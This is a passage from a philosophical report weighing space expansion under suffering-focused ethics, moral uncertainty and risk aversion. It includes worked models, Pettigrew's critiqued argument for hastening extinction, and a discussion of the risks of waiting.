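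Another thought experiment supports a threshold. In it, you can either die painlessly now or endure a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of perfect bliss in a virtual world. Forty years is about 2,000 weeks, so anyone who refuses the bliss either gives the torture more than 2,000 times as much weight per week or thinks no amount of bliss would be enough, and we can't tell which from the refusal alone. Some people would accept the torture, but the Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this entitles them to make the same trade for others. Someone who crosses hot sand to swim in the sea gets to enjoy the swim. If a computer created the pain of the hot sand in one mind and the pleasure of the swim in another, the mind in pain would get nothing in return.

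Vinding (2020) devotes a chapter of *Suffering-Focused Ethics* to the claim that creating happiness is wrong when doing so causes suffering. Knutsson and Vinding argue that severe suffering has a victim, who may find it unbearable and may never have consented to it, whereas nobody is a victim of not having been created. They also doubt that anything has positive value for its own sake. In their view, a life can be flawed or flawless but no better than flawless, and empty space is already flawless, so leaving the galaxies empty would waste nothing.

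The Center on Long-Term Risk offers some support for this with a story about 1,000 Buddhist monks who are meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse and kill them in ten minutes. Nobody can save them, but someone could release a harmless gas that would make them ecstatic until then. Releasing it seems kind but hardly urgent, whereas turning the mild pain of 1,000 people into agony would be terrible. But the story shows at most that contented people don't need more pleasure. One can accept that and still think it good that contented people exist.

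In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a threshold view from two claims about mildly bad lives, meaning lives only just not worth living. Many people think that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of mildly bad ones. Many also think that, however many happy lives there are, enough mildly bad ones would outweigh them.

If ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of mildly bad lives, then a single tortured life must be too. Otherwise, some number of mildly bad lives, say a million, would be at least as bad as one tortured life, and ten million billion would be at least as bad as ten billion tortured lives. Since enough mildly bad lives can outweigh any amount of happiness, it follows that no amount of happiness can make up for one tortured life. The proof assumes that one can rank any two populations, that the rankings are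 consistent, and that the value of adding people doesn't depend on who else exists.

Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion and looks for ways to avoid it. One is to say that some lives are so good that no number of mildly bad ones could outweigh them. Another is to accept that enough mild harm is worse than torture, as the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) does in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*. Both views are hard to believe, though perhaps no harder than the conclusion they avoid.

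### Suffering inside a good expansion

In the launch model, the weight k multiplies the harm of a bad expansion:

E = pB − kqW

With p = 0.5, q = 0.1 and B = W, launching becomes a bad bet once k is above 5, just as it did when W was more than five times B. But k also applies to any suffering in an expansion that goes well.

Suppose 99 percent of the experience in a good expansion is happy, 1 percent is suffering of equal intensity, and suffering counts k times as much as happiness. If all the experience together counts as one unit, the expansion is worth 0.99 − 0.01k, which is negative when k exceeds 99. If 10 percent is suffering, the value is negative when k exceeds 9. Now suppose a bad expansion contains the same amount of experience, all of it suffering. Launching now becomes a bad bet when k exceeds about 4.7 if the good expansion contains 1 percent suffering, or 3 if it contains 10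 percent.

These limits also depend on whether k applies to moments or to whole lives. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, imagines Susan, who lives to 75 and has a mostly pleasant life, except that a psychopath tortures her for weeks. If her life is good on balance when suffering and happiness count equally, someone who gives extra weight only to lives that are bad on balance would be glad that she existed, while someone who gives extra weight to every moment of suffering might not be. If every settler had a happy life in which 1 percent of moments were painful, no value of k would make the expansion worse than nothing if k applied only to whole lives. If instead 1 percent of the settlers suffered all their lives and nobody else suffered, the limit would be 99 whether k applied to moments or to lives.

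On a threshold view, the number of tortured lives matters even if they are a tiny share of the population. Mogensen cites an estimate that about 10²⁸ people can be expected to live in the future. If each of them had only a one in a billion billion chance of a tortured life, we would still expect about ten billion such lives. On this view, a civilization could therefore do extremely well by ordinary standards and still be worse than nothing.

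On a view that counts only suffering, a single toothache would make expanding worse than not expanding, unless the expansion also prevented at least as much suffering elsewhere, which Tomasik thinks unlikely.

### Launching later and never launching

For someone with a moderate k, a long wait could make launching worthwhile. The table shows how small the chance of a bad expansion (q) must be for launching to be better than never launching, when the chance of a good expansion (p) is 0.5 and the suffering inside a good expansion is 1 percent.

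| Weight on suffering (k) | Value of a good expansion | Launching beats never launching if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.5% |
| 90 | 0.09 | 0.05% |
| 99 or more | 0 or less | no value of q |

When k is 10, a civilization that halved the risk from 10 to 5 percent would still need to reduce it slightly more before launching. When k is 50, it would have to eliminate about 95 percent of the risk. When k is 200, launching would be wrong even with no risk, because even a good expansion would be worse than nothing. The civilization would also have to reduce the suffering in a good expansion from 1 percent to less than 0.5 percent. This might be possible, since nobody knows how little suffering a careful civilization could achieve, but it is a different task from avoiding disasters.

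Whoever decides at the end of the wait will use their own value of k. Suppose a civilization reduces the risk to 2 percent and its leaders weigh happiness and suffering equally. They will launch, since they accept any risk below 49 percent. For someone whose k is 50, that launch is worth about −0.76, compared with about −4.76 for launching at once and zero for never launching. Waiting has prevented most of the expected harm, but this person would still much prefer that nobody ever launched.

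Tomasik makes a similar criticism of the hope that later generations will choose well. He expects that most people who discovered a vast new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. He thinks suffering-focused values are likely to lose because people generally want to spread life and consciousness.

Waiting might also change people's minds about k. Tomasik imagines an ideal process of reflection in which people could consider every argument about suffering and even experience extreme suffering under controlled conditions to judge how bad it is. If reducing suffering were the most compelling view, people would come to see that. He does not expect such a process to happen, because the people best at gaining power will probably control the future. Reflection could also lower k, and someone certain that k should be high would count that as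 a loss.

Waiting can do harm if a civilization improves its ships faster than its values. If a launch is bad on average, ships at light speed do about a thousand times as much harm as ships at a tenth of that speed, because they reach about a thousand times as many galaxies. A 10,000-year delay barely offsets this, since it reduces the number of galaxies within reach by only a few parts in a million. Sending slow ships now would not prevent the harm, because a later generation could still send fast ones. Someone with a high k therefore has reason to care about what a civilization does while it waits as well as how long it waits.

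*The Case Against the Stars* concludes that people ought not to start irreversible colonization "now". This is compatible with either a long wait or a permanent ban, so people who disagree about k could all accept it. They would disagree about what to do only when someone proposed ending the wait.

### When the right weight is uncertain

Few people are certain of their own value of k. A common proposal is to treat uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about facts. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as maximizing expected choiceworthiness. One multiplies an option's value on each moral theory by one's credence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total.

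According to Rozendal, Hilary Greaves and Ord found in 2017 that, for very large populations, this method agrees with the theory that adds up everyone's welfare, because on the rival theories they considered, extra people eventually make little or no difference. Rozendal points out that views with a finite k behave differently, because the weighted suffering keeps growing with the population. In one of Rozendal's examples, a huge population has twice as much happiness as suffering. If the happiness counts as 1 and the suffering as 0.5, the population is worth 0.5 when k is 1. When k is 10, happiness counts for a tenth as much, and the population is worth −0.4. The disagreement grows as the population gets larger.

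Combining the two views requires deciding how their units compare. A person whose k is 10 might value happiness as much as everyone else does but think suffering is ten times as bad as they do. Or they might think suffering is as bad as everyone else does but value happiness a tenth as much. Both descriptions lead to the same choices when this person's view is used alone, but they can lead to opposite choices when it is combined with another view.

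Suppose someone gives equal credence to k = 1 and k = 10, and a good expansion contains no suffering. If both views give happiness a weight of 1, the average weight on suffering is 5.5, and launching is worth 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05. If both views instead give suffering a weight of 1, the average weight on happiness is 0.55, and launching is worth 0.275 − 0.1 = 0.175. Launching changes from a bad bet to a good one, even though the moral views, credences and facts are the same in both cases.

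For larger values of k, the difference is extreme. The table shows how much credence in a suffering-focused view is enough to make launching a bad bet, if the rest goes to k = 1:

| Weight in the suffering-focused view | Credence needed if both views agree about happiness | Credence needed if both views agree about suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 89% |
| 100 | 4% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 80% |

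In the middle column, a small credence in a view that gives suffering much more weight is enough to decide the matter, while in the last column even a large majority of one's credence may not be enough. Rozendal calls the second way of scaling unfair favouritism towards the view that counts happiness and suffering equally, because anyone who gives that view half their credence can never have a combined k above 2. But the first way gives a similar advantage to whichever view has the largest k.

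A threshold view, on which no amount of happiness can make up for one tortured life, makes the problem worse. If this view is assumed to agree with others about the value of happiness, it makes torture infinitely bad, and even the slightest credence in it determines the choice. But someone could also have a slight credence in the opposite view, that some kind of bliss makes up for any amount of suffering. The method would then require comparing two infinities and would give no answer.

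Variance normalization is one way to avoid choosing between the scales. It rescales the theories so that each one's values have the same spread over the available options. Rozendal notes that the result depends on which possible futures one includes and how likely one thinks they are, and nobody has a complete list of those futures. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson objects that methods like this can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory one takes seriously.

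In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney proposes, more modestly, comparing theories only when they share principles strong enough to provide a common scale. Supporters of views that differ only in k agree about nearly everything else, but to share a scale they would also have to agree about either how good happiness is or how bad suffering is, and it isn't obvious which. Until someone settles that, moral uncertainty gives a person with some sympathy for suffering-focused views a reason to be wary of launching, but they can't use it to determine how wary to be.

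### Would an empty world be best?

Karl Popper wrote that pain makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a happy person happier. The philosopher R. N. Smart, who gave negative utilitarianism its name, replied in 1958 that anyone who simply wanted to minimize suffering ought to destroy the world, since even a violent end would involve less suffering than letting life go on. Popper answered that he had meant the principle only as one of several rules of thumb for public policy.

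Many suffering-focused views avoid this conclusion. Knutsson and Vinding point out that one can deny that anything has positive value and still think it wrong to kill, or think that death is bad for those who want to live. They add that ordinary utilitarians have a similar problem, since they would have to kill everyone, even painfully, if that made room for a sufficiently happier population. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) revises negative utilitarianism to avoid a duty to end all sentient life, basing it on unmet needs instead of pain.

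The objection also has less force against staying at home, which kills nobody. People on Earth could live out their lives, have children and look after one another while the galaxies stayed empty. Part of the objection remains, because if only suffering counts, a universe full of flourishing people and no suffering would be no better than an empty one. Knutsson and Vinding accept this. Most people would probably see it as a reason to reject the purely negative view, but it doesn't count against a finite k, under which such a universe would be wonderful.

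Mogensen suggests that a threshold view could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that nobody can be confident any life will ever contain it. Human survival might then be good after all. This defence works better for a civilization on one planet than for one spread across billions of galaxies, because even extremely unlikely lives would probably occur in the larger one.

### Toothaches, thresholds and fair trades

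The philosopher Thomas Hurka imagines a choice between creating nothing and creating a world where billions of people are ecstatically happy but one person has a brief toothache. Negative utilitarians would have to choose nothing, which he calls absurd. Knutsson and Vinding reply that nobody can create such a world, and that attempts to create vast happy populations would carry serious risks of much worse suffering. Those risks are a good reason for caution about actual launches, but they give no reason to think that the toothache itself outweighs the ecstasy.

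This example doesn't count against a threshold view, because a toothache is below the threshold. Ord objects to the threshold view by imagining a series of pains that runs from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If each pain is only a finite number of times worse than the next, agony is only a finite number of times worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness should be able to outweigh the agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the view would have to say that somewhere in the series a barely noticeable change makes pain infinitely worse.

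*Against Negative Utilitarianism*, a forum post that raises the same objection, quotes a reply from Knutsson. Each additional unit of happiness might add less value than the one before, so that even an unlimited amount of happiness could never outweigh some finite amount of suffering. On this view, no pain has to be infinitely worse than the next milder one.

This reply implies that a small expansion could be better than either a large one or none at all. Suppose extra happiness stops adding value once total happiness equals all the experience in 1,000 galaxies, while suffering keeps adding up, and 1 percent of experience everywhere is suffering. Even if k is 1, expanding to 10,000 galaxies would be good, expanding to 100,000 would be worth nothing, and expanding to 20 billion would be a catastrophe. Someone who held this view would be especially interested in probes that can copy themselves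 only a limited number of times.

Ord also objects to a finite k. Like Anthis, he sees no natural scale for comparing happiness with suffering, and the best he can find is to measure both by how much they affect a person's own wellbeing. On that scale, if everyone would gladly accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, a k above 2 makes the exchange morally bad even though it makes everyone better off.

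One reply is to apply the extra weight k only to whole lives, like Susan's. The exchange is then good because it improves every life. Ord's argument still counts against giving extra weight to the bad moments in a happy settler's life, but not against giving it to a program that does nothing but suffer so that others can be happy. The worst outcomes of expansion mostly involve suffering like that program's.

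### Bargaining over expansion

Tomasik thinks expansion would probably increase suffering, but he advises people who share this worry not to fight expansion. He gives this advice despite placing little value on happiness. In his essay on Omelas, he writes that since 2022 he has again felt that happiness has "a tiny bit of intrinsic value", but that even vast amounts of it cannot compete with extreme suffering as a moral priority.

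He doubts that anyone could stop expansion without extreme measures, because those who keep developing the technology will eventually hold most of the power and will tend to want to settle space. He therefore recommends a bargain in which people who want to reduce suffering let others expand in return for stronger safeguards. If outright opposition had a one in 1,000 chance of preventing all the suffering, and a bargain would reliably prevent 5 percent of it, the bargain would prevent 50 times as much suffering in expectation. The bargain would also be better if expansion turned out to reduce suffering, since stopping it would then be a mistake.

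Such a bargain could require supporters of expansion to give up very little. The good expansion, in which 99 percent of experience is happy and 1 percent is suffering, is worth 0.98 to someone whose k is 1 and −1.01 to someone whose k is 200. If safeguards removed all the suffering but used up resources that would have produced 1 percent of the happiness, the expansion would be worth 0.98 to both. The supporter would lose nothing, and the opponent would no longer have a reason to object. Real safeguards would be less perfect, but people who value different things can often make trades like this.

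A long wait is another small concession, since waiting 10,000 years would lose only about 2 in a million of the reachable galaxies. People whose k is very high would still prefer that nobody ever launched. Tomasik suggests that waiting and learning is plausibly efficient, in that the winners could compensate the losers, and that further concessions might leave everyone better off.

Tomasik also fears that a hostile campaign against space settlement would make "suffering reducers" a despised group whose concerns nobody took seriously, even though most people already want to prevent suffering. He says he first resisted the case for cooperation, which Carl Shulman had encouraged, but later accepted it.

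Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies were never the first to betray. Tomasik adds that suffering reducers should be ready to stop cooperating temporarily if the other side ignores their concerns. This works only while the two sides keep dealing with each other. Once the ships have left, opponents can no longer withdraw their cooperation, so they would be wise to insist on building in and testing the safeguards before departure.

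## Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Someone who counts happiness and suffering equally can still be warier of launching than its expected value suggests if they are risk-averse. Unlike the suffering weight k, which changes how bad an outcome is, risk aversion changes only how a person chooses when nobody knows which outcome will happen.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses two coffee drinkers to distinguish the two attitudes. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, so it would be worth nothing to them. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but doesn't want to risk going without. Expected utility theory, the rule of maximizing expected value, can explain the second drinker's choice only if we wrongly assume that they like the second cup less.

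Some choices do not fit expected utility theory, no matter what value each outcome has. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. If getting nothing has a value of zero, the first preference implies that 10 percent of the value of $5 million is more than 11 percent of the value of $1 million, while the second implies that it is less.

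The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule that allows both preferences, called risk-weighted expected utility. Suppose an option has three possible outcomes, with values u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Its value is

u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃)(u₃ − u₂)

The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome. It then adds the gain from the worst outcome to the middle one, weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well, and the gain from the middle outcome to the best one, weighted according to the chance of getting the best. The risk function R turns each chance into a weight, from 0 for an impossible outcome to 1 for a certain one. If R(x) = x, the result is the ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person might use R(x) = x², which gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.25. This report uses the general form R(x) = xᶜ, where c stands for caution.

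In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a birdwatcher named Sheila who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit one reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but choosing the first seems reasonable. Buchak's rule recommends the first once c is above about 1.03.

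For a launch with a good, a worthless and a bad outcome, the formula becomes

pᶜB − (1 − (1 − q)ᶜ)W

The table keeps the earlier 50 percent chance of a good expansion worth 1. The second column adds a 10 percent chance of an equally large harm.

| Caution (c) | Value of launching now | Launching beats never launching if q is below (W = 1) | The same limit when W = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 0.40 | 50% | 5% |
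| 1.5 | 0.21 | 25% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 3 | −0.15 | 4.4% | 0.4% |

At equal stakes, launching becomes a bad bet once c exceeds about 2.25. When W is 10 and c is 2, a civilization would have to cut the risk of a bad expansion from 10 percent to below 1.3 percent before launching, rather than to below 5 percent.

However cautious the civilization is, some risk is small enough to accept, because a launch with no chance of disaster is worth pᶜB, which is always more than zero. Someone whose k was above 99 might refuse even that launch because of the 1 percent of suffering in a good expansion, which caution gives no extra weight because it is certain to occur.

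### A case for hastening extinction

Pettigrew uses Buchak's rule to argue that moderately cautious people who want to maximize total happiness should prefer human extinction to survival. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily good life.

| Future | What happens | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | About 10 billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
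| Mediocre | A long future of mixed lives, or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | nearly 99% |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | The same number of people live in unremitting pain for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A rich donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end to humanity. Either gift changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other three outcomes grow or shrink in proportion. Giving to the Happy Future Fund clearly has the highest expected value, since it adds about a billion units, while giving to the Quiet End Foundation loses about as many.

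When c is 1.5 or more, the order reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. An exponent of 1.5 is not extreme, since with it Sheila would accept 35 species for certain instead of a 50% chance of 100.

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but at 1.5 its weight falls from 1,000 to about 3 in 100 million. The miserable future's weight rises from 10 to about 15 in 100 million, nearly five times that of the happy future. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation removes about 15 million units of weighted misery but only about 6 million units of weighted good.

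Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any initial probability of extinction and for gifts with much larger or smaller effects. Settling space would strengthen it, because that would make both extreme futures larger without changing the value of extinction. But if art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, and nothing made the miserable one correspondingly worse, survival could again be the better option at 1.5. At 1.6, the Quiet End Foundation remains the better option even if the happy future is eight times as valuable.

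Pettigrew does not ask anyone to fund such a foundation. He expects many readers to decide that something is wrong with the ethical theory that leads to that recommendation, but he remains agnostic about what to conclude.

### When a good future is likely

The reversal comes more from giving the best future less weight than from giving the worst future more. An exponent of 1.5 increases the weight of the miserable future by only half, but it divides the weight of the happy future by more than 300, because raising a probability to a power above 1 shrinks small probabilities by a much larger factor than large ones.

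Suppose the happy future remains 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but both become more likely. With c at 1.5, their weights compare as follows:

| Chance of the happy future | Chance of the miserable future | Weight of the happy future divided by that of the miserable one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 21 |
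| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 | 47 |

The happy future has the larger weight whenever its chance is above about 1 in 4,400. If its chance were 1 in 2, the miserable future would outweigh it only for someone whose c was above 5.

The model also includes no futures between the happy one and a mediocre one worth a hundred-millionth as much. Suppose there were a 1 percent chance of a future a tenth as good as the happy one, taken from the mediocre future's probability. With an exponent of 1.5, this chance would have a weight of about one in a thousand and would contribute about 10¹⁵ units, more than 600 times the weighted misery. MacAskill is not optimistic about how much of the best future we will achieve, but his estimates still leave plenty of room for such futures. Pettigrew's conclusion therefore depends on assuming that nearly all the value lies in a future with almost no chance of happening.

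### What caution adds to the case for waiting

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it only slightly lowers the chance of disaster. Suppose a launch has an 80 percent chance of a good expansion worth 1 and a 5 percent chance of a bad one worth −1. A period of study lowers the chance of the bad expansion to 4 percent, and shifts the other 1 percent to an outcome worth 0.

The discovery raises the launch's expected value from 0.75 to 0.76, a gain of 0.010. With the exponent c at 2, the launch's value rises from 0.5425 to 0.5616, a gain of about 0.019, so a cautious person values the discovery nearly twice as much as a risk-neutral person does. This is close to the limit, because removing a small chance of the worst outcome is worth at most about c times as much to a cautious person as to a risk-neutral one. With c at 3, it would be worth at most about three times as much.

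Caution also makes the launch less valuable, so delaying it loses less. A 10,000-year wait, which loses 2 parts in a million, breaks even for a risk-neutral civilization if it lowers the chance of disaster by 1.5 in a million. With c at 2, a reduction of about 0.6 in a million is enough. Both thresholds are so small that the lower one would be unlikely to persuade a civilization that was unwilling to wait at the higher one.

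Caution makes some benefits of waiting more valuable and others less. When c is 2, raising the chance of a good expansion from 80 to 81 percent is worth 0.016, but raising it from 10 to 11 percent is worth only 0.002. A risk-neutral civilization would value both at 0.010. If good expansions are unlikely to begin with, a cautious civilization gains much less than a risk-neutral one from a wait that makes them slightly more likely, and most of its reason to wait must come from preventing bad ones.

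### The option Pettigrew leaves out

In Pettigrew's main model, none of the three options changes the relative odds of the futures in which humanity survives, so the only way to make misery less likely is to make survival less likely. A civilization that waits to correct its values is trying to change those relative odds.

Two plans might reduce the chance of a miserable future by the same amount, one by making extinction more likely and the other by making mediocre or happy futures more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) point out in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that the second plan is better at any level of risk aversion, because the only difference is that it replaces misery with something better than extinction.

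In Pettigrew's model, a very small improvement of this kind does as much good as the gift to the Quiet End Foundation. With c at 1.5, it is enough to move about 6 millionths of the miserable future's present probability to the mediocre future.

A cautious person who accepted all Pettigrew's numbers would still want a much larger reduction in the chance of the miserable future, from 10 in 100 million to less than 3 in 100 million, before preferring survival to a certain and painless end. Pettigrew also tries a version in which both charities spend some of the money on improving the odds among surviving futures. At 1.5, a small improvement makes the Happy Future Fund the better choice, but at 2 it can remain the worse choice even after a large improvement.

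For a civilization deciding whether to launch, the equivalent of the Quiet End Foundation is a promise never to leave, which does not require anyone to die. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that extinction could be painless. Most people want children, so a voluntary end is very unlikely. Anyone determined to cause extinction would probably have to use war, engineered diseases or severe climate change. If these failed to kill everyone, they could leave the survivors in the kind of future they were meant to prevent.

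### When a cautious civilization would rather not know

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never does harm on average for someone who maximizes expected value. Under Buchak's rule, however, free evidence can do harm. Campbell-Moore and Salow explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019) that almost any evidence that could change a decision might also mislead and make the decision worse. The possible benefit always makes up for this risk in expected value, but a cautious person, who gives the worst outcomes more weight, may judge that it doesn't.

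Suppose a launch has an 80 percent chance of being worth 1 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −1. A free test has an even chance of showing that the launch is certain to be worth 1. Otherwise, the chance that it is worth 1 falls to 60 percent. A risk-neutral civilization would launch after either result, so the test would not change its decision.

When c is 2, launching without the test is worth 0.28. After an unfavourable result, launching would be worth −0.28, so the civilization would stay at home. Taking the test therefore gives it equal chances of a good expansion and of nothing, which is worth only 0.25, so it would rather launch without it. It could avoid this problem by committing in advance to launch whatever the test showed, but then there would be no point in running the test.

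A test that stops only bad launches cannot cause this problem, because its only effect is to replace harm with nothing. Caution can even make a poor test useful. At equal stakes, the earlier inquiry that wrongly rejected 20 percent of good launches was useless to a risk-neutral civilization. With c at 2, following it doubles the value of the launch, from 0.06 to 0.12.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find a related difficulty with waiting to gain new powers. In their example, there is a 70 percent chance that humanity and a civilization on another planet would both become utopias worth 100 each, and a 30 percent chance that both would become dystopias worth −100 each. With c at 2, one planet's gamble is worth −2, so a cautious humanity would rather die out than take it. If humanity dies out at once, the other planet's gamble still goes ahead. If it waits, it has an even chance of developing the technology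 to prevent that gamble too. Yet waiting is worth −15.5, compared with −2 for dying out at once, although one would expect waiting to be better.

The technology would prevent both utopias and dystopias. Halving the 70 percent chance of utopia reduces its weight from 0.49 to 0.12, while halving the 30 percent chance of dystopia reduces its weight only from 0.51 to 0.28.

The same thing can happen to a launch. With a 50 percent chance of a good expansion, a 10 percent chance of one as bad as the good one is good, and c = 2, launching now is worth 0.06. If the civilization expects political quarrels during the wait to stop half of all launches, good and bad alike, waiting is worth −0.035, which is worse than never launching. A cautious civilization should ask whether waiting would stop mainly bad launches or make any launch less likely.

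### Whose caution counts

Expansion would affect vast numbers of people who have no say in it, so it isn't obvious that those who launch may use their own attitude to risk. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, anyone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude if they know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude "within reason". Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. An even chance of the better outcome then gets a weight of one sixth, which means a c of about 2.6. At that level, the launch with a 50 percent chance of good and a 10 percent chance of equal harm is worth about −0.07, so the principle would forbid it.

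Pettigrew supports a weaker principle. When a choice could do serious harm, he thinks it should combine everyone's attitudes to risk, with extra weight for the cautious. In his example, eight climbers share a rope, and their leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five of the eight would accept the risk and three would not, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. But he does not think the most cautious person should always decide, since a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people consider them too dangerous. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so he concludes that even someone who likes risk may have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

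Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that Pettigrew's approach does not really respect the people affected. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome, then applies a shared risk attitude to the totals. This can override a preference that everyone shares. Suppose Asa and Bea can either have 2 units each for certain or flip a coin to decide which of them gets 5 and which gets nothing. Both are cautious enough to prefer the certain 2. But the coin flip always produces a total of 5 instead of 4, so anyone who looks only at totals must choose it, however cautious they are.

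In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper, Pettigrew argues that a utilitarian has to justify to Asa and Bea the attitude to risk used in the decision, but not the decision itself. Utilitarianism already settles that total welfare is what matters, but it leaves open how to pursue it under uncertainty. Mogensen answers that a duty to justify even the attitude to risk must come from respect for persons, not from the aim of producing good outcomes. He adds that anyone who takes such respect seriously will also think it wrong to override what both people want for themselves.

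The alternative is to evaluate the gamble for each person, using that person's own attitude to risk, and then add up the results. Mogensen thinks this fits the ideal of respect better, but it fails when the choice affects who will exist. A person who exists in only some of the outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so the gamble has no overall value for them. This is true of nearly everyone affected by an expansion. Mogensen considers fixing this by valuing the gamble separately for each possible population, but that can rank a gamble lower merely because one outcome contains an extra person with a life worth living.

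Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk matter, except to someone who represents those people. They suggest that the lead climber should turn back because it is wrong to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient is.

They add that a choice can change the attitudes it is supposed to respect. In one of their examples, a parent can have a child in their turbulent twenties, who might be very happy or very unhappy and would grow up cautious. The parent can instead wait until their settled thirties and have a different child, who would certainly be content but would grow up to love risk. The cautious child would have preferred the safe option and the risk-loving child the gamble, so whichever child the parent has, the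 parent should have chosen otherwise.

Space settlement could create the opposite pattern. If frontier life makes people bold and life at home makes them cautious, settlers would approve of having launched and people at home would approve of having waited. Consulting the people affected would then support whatever the civilization had already done.

Because of these objections, I would not base a duty of caution towards future people on Buchak's principle, but they don't rule out a civilization being cautious on its own account. The case for removing a small chance of disaster needs neither kind of caution, since it already holds at an exponent of 1.

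### Maximin and unknown probabilities

Raising c without limit gives more and more weight to the worst outcome. The rule then approaches maximin, which considers only the worst possible outcome of each option and chooses the option where that outcome is least bad. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends Buchak's rule to infinite weights so that it can include preferences like these.

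Under maximin, a civilization should never launch if there is any chance of a bad expansion, even one in a trillion, because the worst outcome of staying at home is zero. Waiting 10,000 years hardly helps if a bad launch is still possible afterward, because the worst outcome is then only 2 parts in a million less bad. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a milder rule that takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes, with more weight on the best for an optimist. Under his rule, launching beats staying at home if the best outcome gets more than half the weight when the stakes are equal, or more than ten elevenths when W is 10. Neither rule uses probabilities, so reducing the chance of a disaster doesn't improve an option's score unless the chance falls to zero.

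Some people are cautious mainly when they don't know the probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if black is more likely. In both cases, people seem to choose the bet whose odds they know.

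One rule for such cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to calculate an option's expected value under every probability that fits the evidence and judge the option by the lowest result. Suppose a launch has an 80 percent chance of leading to a good expansion, worth 1, and a bad expansion is worth −10. If the best guess for q, the chance of a bad expansion, is 5 percent, the expected value is 0.3. But if the evidence allows anything from 1 to 20 percent, the lowest expected value is −1.2, so under this rule the civilization should not launch. It could launch only after research had ruled out every estimate of 8 percent or more.

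## What else can go wrong during the wait

The main loss from waiting discussed so far is the galaxies that recede out of reach, about 2 parts in a million over 10,000 years. But a civilization that stays in one planetary system for that long could also die out, or a rival could leave first. Either could cause a far greater loss than the expansion of space does.

### Dying out at home

Excess hazard (H) is the added chance, caused by waiting, that no expansion ever happens. It includes extinction, and also any collapse after which the survivors never regain the means to leave. If Δq is again the amount by which the wait lowers the chance of a bad expansion, waiting is now worth

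(1 − H)(1 − d)(E + ΔqW)

The cosmic loss d is too small to matter here, so waiting beats launching now when

Δq > HE / ((1 − H)W)

The usual launch has a 50 percent chance of a good expansion and a 10 percent chance of an equally large harm, so E is 0.4. If the hazard H is 10 percent, the wait must lower the chance of a bad expansion by 4.4 percentage points. That is about 55,000 times the reduction needed without the hazard, which was 8 in 10 million.

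The table shows how the results change as the possible harm grows. The last column is for a civilization that learns exactly how its expansion would turn out and expands only if the outcome would be good.

| Harm (W) | Value of launching now (E) | Fall in q needed if H is 10% | Highest H that complete learning could repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 4.4 percentage points | 20% |
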